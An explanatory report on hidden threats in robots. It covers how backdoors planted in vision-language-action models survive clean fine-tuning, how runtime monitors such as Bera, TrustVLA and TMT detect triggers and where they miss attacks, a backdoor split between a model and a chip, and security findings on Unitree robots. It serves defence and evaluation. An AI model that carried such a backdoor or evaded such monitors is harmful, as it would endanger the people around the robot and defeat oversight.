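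Those searches seem hard to run on a robot's model, which has no short list of labels. *TMT* (2026) points out that a backdoor in a VLA need not produce the same output each time, because the right movement depends on the task and on where the arm is. VLAs also contain large language models, and Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is infeasible for these models because of the number of possible text inputs. Adapting a detector from images to text already took their teams significant work.

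Scanners also find weaknesses that nobody planted. If most training pictures of cows show grass, a model may learn to report a cow whenever a picture contains grass. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and warn that an attacker could exploit them much like planted ones. They are worth fixing, but finding one is not in itself evidence of sabotage.

A clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) ran Neural Cleanse and a second scanner on image classifiers containing a backdoor called DFBA. Neither scanner flagged any of the classifiers on any of the four image datasets.

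### Retraining on clean data

Fine-tuning a downloaded model on clean recordings does not reliably remove a backdoor. It only corrects mistakes on the examples it uses, and none of the clean examples contains the trigger. The backdoor disappears only if fine-tuning happens to change the weights it depends on.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed an attack called INFUSE around this fact. They fine-tuned a clean VLA on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read joint positions and produce movements. They then trained a backdoor into only the stable parts and fine-tuned the result on clean data, as a customer would.

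The INFUSE team tested the fine-tuned models on a real Franka arm with three tasks: knocking an object over, covering one with a towel and putting one in a box. The trigger was an everyday object such as a blue mug. INFUSE trains the model to make movements the attacker has chosen, but the team measured only whether the arm completed its ordinary task, not whether it made those movements.

| Model after clean fine-tuning | Task success without the trigger | Task success with the trigger | Attack score |
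|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 29.3% | 29.0% | n/a |
| BadVLA | 28.0% | 19.0% | 36.6% |
| INFUSE | 28.3% | 5.3% | 79.8% |

The attack score, also used in *BadVLA*, measures lost task success, not a share of trials. When the task was to knock an object over, the unpoisoned arm succeeded 46% of the time without the trigger and 45% with it. The INFUSE arm succeeded 44% of the time without the trigger and 8% with it, so its score is (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or 78.6%.

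This arm performed poorly to begin with, so a score of 79.8% corresponds to a fall of only 23 percentage points. The effect is still real, because the trigger object made no difference to the unpoisoned model. In simulation, where the robots performed much better, INFUSE scored 95.3% on the model OpenVLA and BadVLA scored 31.7%. The score after fine-tuning depended heavily on which parts of the model Zhou and colleagues trained the backdoor into. It was 42.2% when they used the whole model and 10.8% when they used only the parts that change most.

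They had one advantage over a real attacker, because they picked the stable parts by fine-tuning on the same groups of tasks they later used for testing. A publisher of base models would have to guess which tasks customers will fine-tune on. That may not be very difficult if fine-tuning usually leaves the image and language parts nearly unchanged.

*Sleeper Agents*, a study that Reese and colleagues cite, found similar persistence in language models, where planted behaviours survived several kinds of safety training. Training a model against its own bad behaviour sometimes made it better at recognising the trigger.

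Harsher repairs can leave the robot unable to do its tasks. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning, which removes suspicious units from the model. On one set of simulated tasks, the pruned INFUSE model failed all 500 runs in which the trigger was absent. The paper also tested resetting the 20% of modules that differed most from a clean base copy. This kept most of the robot's skill and lowered the attack's effect from 100% to 60% on average, though it remained at 99% on one set of tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' own version of that test, the reset barely helped. Someone who downloads a poisoned base model also may not have a clean copy to compare it with.

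Retraining works much better once the developer has discovered the trigger. *TMT* describes a repair that uses the poisoned model as a teacher. A new copy of the model is shown each scene with and without the trigger, and is trained in both cases to make the movement the teacher makes without it. In simulation, this raised task success with the trigger present from almost zero to between 92% and 96% for three attacks, and lowered success without the trigger by at most 2.2 points. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as an unsolved problem, because a repaired model may remain partly vulnerable.

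### Watching for the trigger while the robot runs

A monitor looks for a trigger's effect inside the model while it runs, so the backdoor doesn't have to be found in advance. A VLA divides each camera image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model gives some tokens more weight than others, which is called attention. Three monitoring systems published in 2026 read these internal numbers, so none of them can run on a computer that doesn't give its owner access to the model's internals.

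**Bera**, by Li and colleagues, relies on a pattern they observed in poisoned models. In the early layers, attention looks much the same whether or not the trigger is present, but in the deeper layers it shifts from the task to the trigger. Bera first measures how far each token lies from those in clean, successful runs:

s = (b − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (b − μ)

Here b is the token, μ is the average clean token and Σ describes how clean tokens normally vary, so a difference counts for less if clean tokens often differ in that way. Bera selects the outlying tokens that also attract unusual attention in the deeper layers, blanks out their patches and uses a second model to fill in what was probably behind them. The robot then acts on the repainted image.

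The team trained real robots to perform a dangerous action, such as hitting a teddy bear, whenever a checkerboard was in view. Without a defence, the robots did so in 90% to 97% of triggered trials, depending on the model and the task, compared with 3% to 13% with Bera. Some robots defended by Bera avoided the dangerous action but still failed their original task, which the robot completed in 74% of triggered trials on one of the two models. When no checkerboard was in view, the success rate fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one trial in 30.

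With only 30 trials per task, one successful attack is compatible with a true success rate as high as 17%. The checkerboard also covered a tenth of the camera's view, which makes it easy to remove. A red bottle cap that fit the scene better was harder to remove. The household objects that attackers have used as triggers on other robot arms are more like the bottle cap.

**TrustVLA** estimates how uncertain the model is about each patch of an image. This uncertainty normally varies across the image, but in the poisoned models that Fu and colleagues examined, the trigger made it almost uniform in the late layers. TrustVLA combines this sign with two related ones into a score, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold set from clean runs. It then looks for the cause by covering a small area of the image and recalculating the score. If the score returns to normal, TrustVLA fills that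 area in from its surroundings and lets the robot continue. If it finds no such area, the robot should stop.

Covering the area and checking again makes sense because a robot also attends closely to the can it is supposed to pick up. The simulated robot completed 74% of triggered tasks when attention alone determined what to cover, and 88% with the full method.

In the main simulations, the trigger wiped out all of the robot's success when there was no defence. With TrustVLA, the average loss was 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE. Success on clean tasks fell by no more than 1.2 points, and there were no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each attack. On a real arm with a purple block as the trigger, the results were weaker:

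| Task | Poisoned, no trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries into a bowl | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Stacking blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

An attacker who knows about TrustVLA could train a backdoor to keep the score normal. Fu and colleagues tried this at two settings, and TrustVLA still caught all 50 triggered runs at each. They limit their claims to compact triggers that the camera can see. Bühler and Schutera used a made-up word as the trigger, and Guo and colleagues used the robot's starting pose. Neither leaves anything in the picture to cover up, so at best the robot would stop.

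**TMT** raises an alarm and leaves the image alone. It learns from clean runs what tokens look like when they enter the model, and how they change from one layer to the next. An alarm follows if the tokens look wrong, or if they change in a way that TMT did not predict. Its developers wanted it to work on tasks it had not seen, so they trained it on three simulated tasks and tested it on seven others. They ran TrustVLA on the same tasks:

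| Attack | Attacker's aim | Caught by TMT | TMT false alarms | Caught by TrustVLA | TrustVLA false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Any failure | 100% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
| GoBA | A different task | 83% | 8.6% | 18% | 51% |
| DropVLA | An open gripper | 74% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

GoBA is harder to notice because the robot still picks up and puts down an object competently, as it does in normal operation. TrustVLA's poor figures come from a rival team's adaptation, which TrustVLA's own developers might have tuned better. Even so, TrustVLA's excellent results against BadVLA and INFUSE do not extend to every visual trigger.

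TMT's figures on unfamiliar tasks also depend on earlier exposure to the backdoor. TMT monitors one step between layers, which it selects after a first suspected attack on a familiar task. The half of TMT that needs no such incident caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15% of DropVLA runs on the unfamiliar tasks.

TMT can also be too slow. Its alarm for DropVLA came on average nearly six decisions after the trigger appeared, and each decision covers several movements. In Xu and colleagues' original experiments, the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second, so an alarm that late would not stop the arm from dropping what it was holding. The alarm for GoBA usually came at the first decision, early enough to stop the arm before it reached the wrong object.

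On a real robot arm poisoned with GoBA, TMT caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms across 30 runs of each of two unfamiliar tasks. RND, a simpler, general-purpose anomaly detector from 2018, did equally well, so a developer could reasonably start with it.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a warehouse robot does 1,000 tasks a day and its monitor wrongly stops it on 1% of them, or ten times a day. If a real trigger turns up once a year, staff will deal with about 3,650 false alarms for each true one, and they will probably have learned to press restart without looking long before the true one comes. Stopping can also be dangerous if the robot is walking or carrying something heavy.

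TMT's false-alarm rate in the GoBA test was 0.6% when it had trained on all the tasks and 8.6% when the tasks were new. The warehouse robot would make six false stops a day at the first rate and 86 at the second, so a robot that is often given new work is harder to monitor. TrustVLA did much better, with no false alarms in 2,000 runs, but by the rule of three its true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or one or two stops a day. A change of lighting or a new camera could raise that rate.

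The Bera paper gives no false-alarm rate. A false alarm would repaint a harmless part of the picture, perhaps the part that contains the object the robot needs, without stopping the robot. The only sign of false alarms in the results is the small drop in success on clean tasks.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *TMT* reports results for an older detector, STRIP, which scored a triggered GoBA run higher than a clean one 94% of the time. At the threshold chosen beforehand, STRIP raised no false alarms but caught only 4% of the attacks. Choosing a better threshold would have required examples of the attack.

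### HAMLOCK: a backdoor split between model and chip

All these defences assume that the backdoor is entirely in the model. In HAMLOCK, Amgain and colleagues split it between the model and the chip. They change a few of the model's weights so that one to three of its internal units give an unusually high value when the trigger is in the picture. These high values don't affect the model's own output, which is still correct. A hardware trojan in the chip monitors those units and, when they are all high, adds a large amount to the score of the label the attacker wants.

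A tester who examines the model alone finds no wrong answers. Clean retraining doesn't help either, even if the developer knows the trigger and includes it in the training pictures, because the model already labels those pictures correctly. After several kinds of retraining and pruning, the complete attack still succeeded at least 89% of the time.

The team tested HAMLOCK on handwritten digits, road signs and two collections of general photographs. Without the altered chip, at most 0.6% of triggered pictures received the attacker's label. With the altered chip, the one-unit version succeeded every time and the three-unit version succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

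The attacker must control both the model and the chip, which one company can sometimes do alone. If a customer trains a clean model and sends it to a hardware firm to load onto a custom chip, that firm can alter both.

The added circuit is tiny because the model recognises the trigger, which is the difficult part. The circuit increased the chip's area and power use by as little as 0.01%, though the power increase reached 3.4% in one compact chip design. These figures are estimates from design software, since the team did not manufacture a chip.

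Amgain and colleagues argue that ordinary hardware tests would miss the trojan, but they did not run any. They are probably right about functional testing, because a tester is unlikely to trigger the trojan by chance. Their argument against power measurements is weaker for the design with the 3.4% increase, which a laboratory with a clean reference chip might well notice. Photographing the silicon and comparing it with the layout could also work. Puschner and colleagues found every extra cell in the four chips they examined, so this method should reveal a circuit added by the foundry. It would miss one added by the design house, because that circuit would also be in the layout.

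The team did try two tests that feed pictures to the complete system and check its answers. Both did little better than guessing. They did about as badly on DFBA, an ordinary backdoor with no hardware component, so this result reflects the weakness of the tests more than any special stealth in HAMLOCK.

The biggest limit on using HAMLOCK against robots is the kind of chip it targets. It is designed for low-power custom chips that run AI models, and excludes ordinary graphics processors and general-purpose processors. A humanoid's primary computer usually runs its models on a graphics processor or something similar, so the attack suits a smart camera or a small drone better. The experiments also tested only image classifiers, where changing one score changes the answer. Steering an arm to a chosen place would take a long series of coordinated changes. If the owner installed a new model that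 the hardware firm had not altered, the trojan would have no signal to respond to.

The split also gives an investigator a way to find the fault after an accident. If the device kept its camera images, the investigator could run them through the same model on an ordinary computer. An output clearly different from the device's would suggest a fault in the chip or in the software that loaded the model onto it.

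## What can an owner find out about a robot's primary computer?

Someone has to copy files from a robot's primary computer before they can scan its model for a backdoor or rerun its camera images after an accident. Some manufacturers don't let owners copy these files. The owner of such a robot can watch it move and record its network traffic, but can't read the software that keeps it upright or the data it sends to outside servers.

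### What makes a computer opaque

The owner may have no login for the primary computer. The manufacturer may have encrypted the settings and kept the firmware closed, supplying the finished program without its source code. The same computer may also run start-up checks that no manual describes and exchange data with servers whose purpose nobody has explained.

| What the owner finds | An ordinary reason for it | What it could hide |
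|---|---|---|
| No login | Owners could break the balance software | Programs the owner doesn't know about |
| Encrypted settings | Rivals could copy them | Server addresses, or features the maker can switch on |
| Closed firmware | The code is a trade secret | A remote-access backdoor |
| Undocumented start-up checks | The robot tests its motors and sensors | A condition that disables the robot |
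| Unexplained network traffic | Updates and fault reports | Recordings of people and buildings |

Each of these features has an ordinary reason, so none proves malice, but they make an innocent fault hard to tell from a deliberate restriction. *Current State*, one university user's notes on a faulty humanoid, describes a movement computer that started its programs and announced 77 data channels but sent nothing on any of them. The user guessed that the robot was waiting for activation by an app or remote control. A broken part might look the same from outside, and the user had no login to check. An unofficial way into the computer no longer worked on the installed firmware, and a security fix that closes such a route to attackers can also remove the owner's only way to inspect the computer.

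The same user saw the computer contact servers belonging to ZeroTier, a service that joins distant machines into one private network, and labelled this a backdoor for the manufacturer. The connections show that the robot runs software that can provide remote access, but they don't show that anyone used it. The user was planning to ask the manufacturer to repair the robot over that link, which is a legitimate reason to have one.

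### Two computers in one robot

That robot was a G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree and the best-studied example of an opaque primary computer. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) gives a base price of about $13,500. It also cites a press report that academic and research institutions and independent developers accounted for 74% of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2025. These customers are more likely than most to want to look inside the robot.

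The developer version, the G1 EDU, has two computers. One, built around a Rockchip RK3588 chip, runs Unitree's movement software, and Unitree does not give owners access to this computer. Owners may run their own programs on the other, an Nvidia Jetson Orin NX. A G1 guide by the robotics company Weston Robot gives login details for the Jetson and lists the movement computer as "Not accessible to public".

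Owners can still control the robot's movements. According to *Unitree G1*, a set of developer notes, a program on the owner's side can switch off the factory walking software and command every joint directly. The notes warn that if the factory software is still running, the robot may try to carry out both sets of commands at once. Owners can't read the factory software, which normally keeps the G1 from falling over, but they can easily make the robot fall by overriding it.

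### Inside the G1

For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took a G1 apart and examined the software on its movement computer. The paper leaves out how he gained access to the software, for safety reasons.

The main circuit board sits behind the chest plate and carries the RK3588, 8 GB of memory, a wireless module and the power electronics for the motors. *Cybersecurity AI*, a shorter companion paper by Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), adds that the board had exposed debugging contacts, which engineers use to test it. Several chips lacked tamper-evident packaging, and the board had no separate security chip to protect its keys. Someone with a screwdriver and enough time might therefore be able to read or alter the firmware. An owner who tries this loses the warranty, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, an assessment by CIIRC CTU at the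 Czech Technical University.

Mayoral-Vilches also lists several flaws in the RK3588's drivers and start-up software that are known from public records about the chip, not from attacks on the G1. One of them matters only if the robot uses an affected version of the start-up program.

A supervising program on the movement computer manages 26 services, 22 of which start in normal use. The services handle tasks including walking, speech, updates and status reports, and if someone stops one, the supervisor restarts it. The robot's middleware is ROS 2 Foxy, which its maintainers stopped supporting in May 2023, more than two years before the study. The messaging library beneath it dates from about 2022 and was at least three releases behind. Unsupported software gets no routine security fixes from its maintainers, so Unitree's engineers would have to write their own, and an owner can't tell whether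 they have. Messages between the robot's programs travel unencrypted, so someone on the same local network could read its sensor data.

### Encryption with one shared key

Unitree protects the G1's settings files with two layers of encryption. The outer layer uses Blowfish, an established cipher, with a 128-bit key. Trying every possible key of that length is infeasible, but Unitree put the same key in every G1 and stored it in the software, where Mayoral-Vilches' search program found it in less than 0.02 seconds. Anyone who extracts the key from one robot can remove the outer layer on all the others. Unitree also used the cipher in its simplest mode, which encrypts each eight-byte block separately. Identical blocks therefore look the same as each other after encryption, leaving patterns for an attacker to study.

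The inner layer is different on each robot. It starts from a number, the seed, that the software calculates from hardware identifiers such as the robot's network address. It then produces a chain of further numbers by the rule

X(n+1) = (a × X(n) + c) mod 2^32

where a and c are constants. The software takes the top eight bits of each number and uses them to scramble one byte of the file. Anyone who knows the seed can calculate the whole chain, and there are only about 4.3 billion possible seeds, few enough for a computer to try. But the software seems to apply a further transformation as well, which Mayoral-Vilches could not identify in more than 500 attempts. He therefore never fully decrypted the files this way, although his abstract suggests that the shared key makes this possible.

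### A B+ for security

Mayoral-Vilches gives the G1 a B+ and calls its security architecture probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot so far. In a comparison with the industry average, he credits the robot with "No Hardcoded Secrets", but he also found a key stored in the software of every unit, which is a hardcoded secret. The credit may refer to login passwords, which the robot generates afresh each time it starts. The companion paper repeats the claim and also describes a second shared key, which protects Bluetooth traffic.

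Later work shows that the credit for having no hardcoded secrets is wrong. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes another fixed key on the G1 EDU, stored where any program on the computer could read it. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the encryption on firmware updates for all of Unitree's current robots relied on key material that outsiders could obtain. An outsider could therefore alter an update and a robot would still accept it, although nobody had published a way to insert an altered update into the update process.

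The B+ seems to reward the effort Unitree put into locking the computer, which is different from making it safe for the owner. In one chapter, Mayoral-Vilches treats the encryption and the block on debugging tools as signs of excellent engineering. In the next, he says they suggest that Unitree foresaw attempts to switch off surveillance. Both interpretations fit, since the locks keep both rivals and the owner away from the settings.

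It is just as unclear whether the robot's flaws are deliberate. Makris and Finisterre found a Bluetooth flaw that gives strangers control of the robot. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Makris asks whether Unitree introduces such weaknesses on purpose or through sloppy development, and he considers both answers "equally bad".

### How much data leaves the robot

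On 9 September 2025 Mayoral-Vilches recorded ten minutes of the G1's outgoing data, intercepting it inside the computer just before encryption so he could read it. The robot connects to two outside servers within five seconds of starting. Every five minutes it sent a status report of about 4.6 kilobytes, containing battery voltages, the robot's tilt, joint positions and temperatures, a list of running programs, and processor and memory use. He found no notice to the user, no request for consent and no way to opt out.

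Both papers also give transmission rates of 1.03 megabits per second to one server and 0.39 to the other. Sustained for a day, these rates would amount to about 15 gigabytes, which is hard to reconcile with a small report every five minutes. Mayoral-Vilches' own byte counts show much lower average rates, with the robot sending 187,378 bytes to the first server and 27,301 to the second in ten minutes.

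| Basis of the estimate | Average rate (kbit/s) | Data per day |
|---|---|---|
| Status reports alone | 0.12 | 1.3 MB |
| All bytes counted in ten minutes | 2.9 | 31 MB |
| The two published rates, if sustained | 1,420 | 15 GB |

At the published rates, the robot would have sent about 107 megabytes in those ten minutes, roughly 500 times what he counted. The rates can't be averages, even though the main study describes the transmission as continuous. They are probably the speed of each connection while it was carrying data. At 1.03 megabits per second, one status report takes about 0.04 seconds to send.

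Headlines such as Ammon News' *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes* are therefore right about the interval. But the robot's reports don't account for all the traffic. Three reports total less than 14 kilobytes, while the first server received 187 kilobytes. Encryption and maintaining the connection would add some data, but it isn't clear what made up the rest.

The byte count is also relevant to the most serious accusation, that the robot sends out sound and pictures. The main study's abstract lists audio and visual data among the things transmitted. The G1 is equipped to do this, with microphones that record continuously, a high-definition camera and a software component for streaming video to the cloud. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge in the companion paper that their limited inspection could not confirm this kind of surveillance. At 2.9 kilobits per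 second, the two connections carried far too little data for continuous video and too little for ordinary recorded speech.

A short clip or a written transcript would have fitted within the traffic totals. The totals also leave out a third connection, which the robot's conversation service keeps open to another server, and ten minutes is a very short sample. The capture is good evidence that the robot sends status reports without telling its user, but it provides no evidence that the robot sends recordings.

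Status reports can still be sensitive. CIIRC CTU notes that joint and motion data collected over a long period reveal how people use a robot and, indirectly, the layout of the rooms it moves through.

### Who did the study, and how Unitree replied

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company that develops an AI hacking tool called CAI, partly with European Union money. In both papers the tool runs on the G1 and prepares an attack on Unitree's servers, which the team did not carry out. Both papers conclude that robots need AI defences of this kind, so the company stands to gain from alarming findings. This is a reason to discount phrases like "espionage platform", which go well beyond what the captured messages contained, but not to doubt that the messages are real.

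Nobody seems to have repeated the traffic capture. CIIRC CTU writes that the public evidence comes mainly from these two papers and that no one has replicated it at scale across firmware versions. A year after the study, Humanoid.guide still knew of no independent audit that had settled the dispute. Other researchers have confirmed some of the findings. Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described heavily scrambled programs in Unitree's firmware at the Chaos Computer Club's congress in December 2025, and a separate researcher, Olivier Laflamme, reported the newer fixed key on the G1 EDU.

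Unitree replied on 29 September 2025 that it had fixed most of the reported problems and would soon send out updates, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Deep News' *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Unitree also said its robots work offline by default and go online only if the customer sets this up. Unitree said a connected robot may send basic information, such as its serial number and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's own country, but that it collects no private or sensitive data without authorisation.

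The capture is consistent with much of Unitree's reply. Battery voltages and motor temperatures are health data, but the position of every joint and a list of running programs are hard to call "basic information". Unitree and Mayoral-Vilches disagree about where the servers are, and he places them in China's network. A settings file in his study lists one server address for China and another, with "global" in its name, as the default elsewhere. This fits Unitree's account somewhat better, but the name doesn't establish where the server is. Unitree's reply also doesn't address the complaint about notice, because connecting the robot to use an online function doesn't tell a customer that it will report its condition every five minutes.

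Owners can't easily check the promised repairs either. In August 2026, Laflamme disclosed two new ways to take over the G1 EDU. The Hacker News could not find any Unitree guidance confirming which firmware release fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), so an owner who has installed every update still doesn't know whether the robot is safe from those attacks.

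### What an owner can learn from the network

An owner who connects the robot through their own router can record which servers it contacts, when, and how much data it sends. This needs no access to the primary computer. A G1 owner who did this could have ruled out continuous video to the two servers from the byte counts alone. CIIRC CTU recommends starting the recording when the robot is first switched on. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) suggests establishing what traffic is normal for each gait and each type of remote control, so that new traffic stands out.

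The owner cannot read the contents of the messages, because the robot encrypts them before they reach the router. Gong and colleagues review research showing that the size and timing of encrypted messages can still reveal a robot's movements or a household's routine. This gives the owner a little information, which an eavesdropper could also get.

A robot can also bypass the router. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), a later study that used the same Alias tool on three consumer robots, describes a robot lawnmower with a mobile-data connection that works independently of the home Wi-Fi. The researchers found no documented way for the user to turn this connection off. The mower had stored more than 456 megabytes of maps of the property, including its boundaries. An owner who monitored only the home network would not see whether the mower sent these maps over the mobile connection.

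### Other robots and cars

Like Unitree, the Chinese company AgiBot separates movement from the owner's programs. Its X2 Ultra humanoid has one computer for movement, one for interaction with people and one for developers. *On-board Computer*, a page of AgiBot's developer manual, strictly prohibits owners from building or running their own software on the movement computer "to avoid safety risks". The rule doesn't cover whether owners may read what is already on that computer.

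Carmakers generally keep their source code closed too. A garage can plug into a standard diagnostic socket and read fault codes, but these show what the car's software reports about itself. Those reports can leave out a lot, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015 showed. Software in the company's diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and applied the full pollution controls only during them. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road, without reading any code.

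Measurement worked because anyone with the right equipment can sample exhaust. It would work less well for a robot that misbehaves only on command, since an outsider would have to be measuring while it misbehaved.

### Closed computers or independent inspection?

Manufacturers have good reasons to keep the primary computer closed. The walking software is among the most valuable things a humanoid company owns, and a rival with the source code could skip years of work. A locked computer is also harder for a thief or a dishonest repair shop to alter.

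The safety argument is the strongest one, in my reading of these cases, only where it concerns changes to the software.

Testers certify a particular version of the walking program, so if the owner rewrites it, the certificate no longer applies to that robot. A robot can also fall if two programs send conflicting commands to the same joints. Qu, Xu and Xiao unlocked movements that Unitree's firmware blocks on cheaper models such as the G1 AIR. If Unitree blocks them for safety, this is the kind of tampering that keeping the primary computer closed should prevent, but Unitree may just be reserving the movements for customers who pay more.

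None of this requires keeping everyone from reading the software. An inspector could examine the source code and unencrypted traffic without being able to install anything, and could sign a confidentiality agreement to protect trade secrets. Secrecy has not kept attackers out of the G1. At least three groups of researchers broke in, and strangers nearby could use the Bluetooth flaw to get more control over the movement computer than its owner had.

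Ten minutes of readable traffic revealed more about the G1's reports than months of encrypted traffic would have. But giving every owner a login would create new risks, because attackers steal and guess passwords. Read-only access for independent inspectors is a better compromise, provided the manufacturer also tells owners every server the robot contacts, what it sends to each and how to stop the transmission.

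Inspection is slow and expensive, and the next update can make the result obsolete. The inspector also has to know that the robot is running the code they examined. This requires attestation, in which the device provides cryptographic evidence of which software it has started. Reading the source code won't reveal a backdoor in a model's weights or a trojan in the chip.

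## Has any of this happened outside the laboratory?

Some of it has. Researchers have found an undisclosed remote-access service in a robot dog that Unitree sold worldwide, and serious vulnerabilities in the company's later robots. But none of the best-known cases involves a confirmed hardware trojan or poisoned model in a working robot or vehicle.

What people have actually shown varies a great deal from case to case:

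| What somebody has shown | Cases |
|---|---|
| A planted circuit | Spying hardware in USB cables, according to leaked documents, but nothing in a robot or vehicle |
| Poisoned training data | None of these cases |
| A remote-access backdoor | Unitree's Go1 robot dog |
| A vulnerability | Bluetooth set-up on four Unitree models; the dashboard computer of a BYD pickup |
| Ordinary maker's access that someone could misuse | Yutong electric buses |
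| Hidden access of disputed origin | A military-grade chip (2012) |
| A suspicion without public proof | Radios in inverters and batteries; implants on server boards (2018) |

### The hidden service in the Go1

Unitree released the Go1 in 2021. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later found the Bluetooth flaw, noticed a remote-access program called CloudSail on their own Go1s. It starts when the robot does and, if the robot is online, can open a tunnel, a private link through firewalls that would normally block incoming connections. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a notice from AHA!, the security group that helped them publish the finding, Unitree did not mention the service in the robot's documentation and gave owners no choice about it.

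Anyone with the right key could see which dogs were connected and watch their live camera feeds without logging in. They could also take full control if the owner had never changed the default password, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. Makris and Finisterre confirmed this on each other's robots. The service's records listed 1,919 devices that had connected, but only two were still active, according to SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs*. The researchers did not establish whether anyone had misused the access.

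Unitree called the problem a vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree blamed hackers for illegally obtaining a key held by the outside company that ran the service. It said the service was meant to let customers control their robots remotely, and that the Go1 stays offline unless the customer connects it. It also said it had not hidden anything, because anyone who logged in to the robot could see the program's files, and a service agreement on its website described the risks.

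This is a reasonable defence against the charge of spying, but a poor one against the charge of not telling customers, because an owner would have to know about the tunnel before looking for its service agreement. The Go1 therefore had a remote-access backdoor, whether or not Unitree meant to leave one.

Some evidence suggests that the service was an abandoned product. Makris and Finisterre found the remains of an older tunnel program and an unfinished payment page for the service, though they wondered whether the page was just an excuse. Makris told Axios that they could not say whether Unitree had intended surveillance or had simply been sloppy, but John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called it "intentional".

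They had first raised their suspicion with Unitree on Twitter in December 2023. They published in March 2025, and Unitree cancelled the key within about three days. Unitree says it shut down the whole service on 29 March and that its later models never used the service. This route is closed as long as the service stays shut, but AHA! advised owners to disable the program on the robot too, because Unitree could issue a new key.

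### The Bluetooth flaw

Unitree's robots use Bluetooth when an owner first connects them to Wi-Fi. In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed that the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids did not properly check who was sending the set-up messages, so a stranger within Bluetooth range could take complete control. A hijacked robot could then find and take over other Unitree robots nearby without anyone directing it. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid.

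Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May, and Unitree stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they went public, Unitree made a general promise of fixes. It did not identify the Bluetooth flaw, so owners could not tell from the promise whether Unitree had fixed it.

In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches suggested turning Bluetooth off and connecting the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. Makris was particularly concerned about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing. He said he had tried to warn the force before publishing but got no answer.

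### Buses and a pickup that their makers can reach

In 2025 the Norwegian public transport operator Ruter tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus receives software updates through a Romanian SIM card. The same mobile connection reaches the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The VDL bus could not receive updates over the air. Neither bus's cameras were connected to the internet.

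Yutong told a German newspaper that it was technically impossible to control or deactivate its European buses from China. According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025), Yutong said that the communications unit has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates need the operator's approval. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the bus remotely, but the two companies dispute whether Yutong could cut the power. Ruter called this a theoretical risk and had no record of it happening.

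Yutong's British dealer, Pelican, said it installs all software updates by hand, with physical access to the bus. Jalopnik's *Norway Discovers Its Chinese-Made Buses Can Be Remotely Turned Off* notes that this contradicts what Ruter found, although British buses may be set up differently. A British government inquiry that ended in January 2026 agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible but found no evidence of sabotage, according to RSIS's *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026).

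The Danish operator Movia gave a milder account of the Norwegian results. In Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), Movia says that advisers who presented the findings told a conference that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus, and that the problem affected all vehicles with this kind of electronics. Movia later commissioned a review from the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater risk. But EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test a bus. The review therefore can't establish which systems can be reached through the SIM card.

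Ruter also learned of vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. The provider has since fixed them. They may have been the more urgent problem, because Yutong would lose customers everywhere if it switched off a city's buses, while an outsider who broke into the platform would have no such reason to hold back.

In a 2026 demonstration on the Australian television programme *Four Corners*, the security firm Fortify Labs interfered with its own BYD Shark 6 pickup. Fortify Labs' *BYD Shark 6* (2026) explains that the team simulated the remote access a manufacturer already has, in order to show how someone could abuse it. The team first broke into the dashboard computer with a publicly known technique, although the pickup's system showed every available update as installed.

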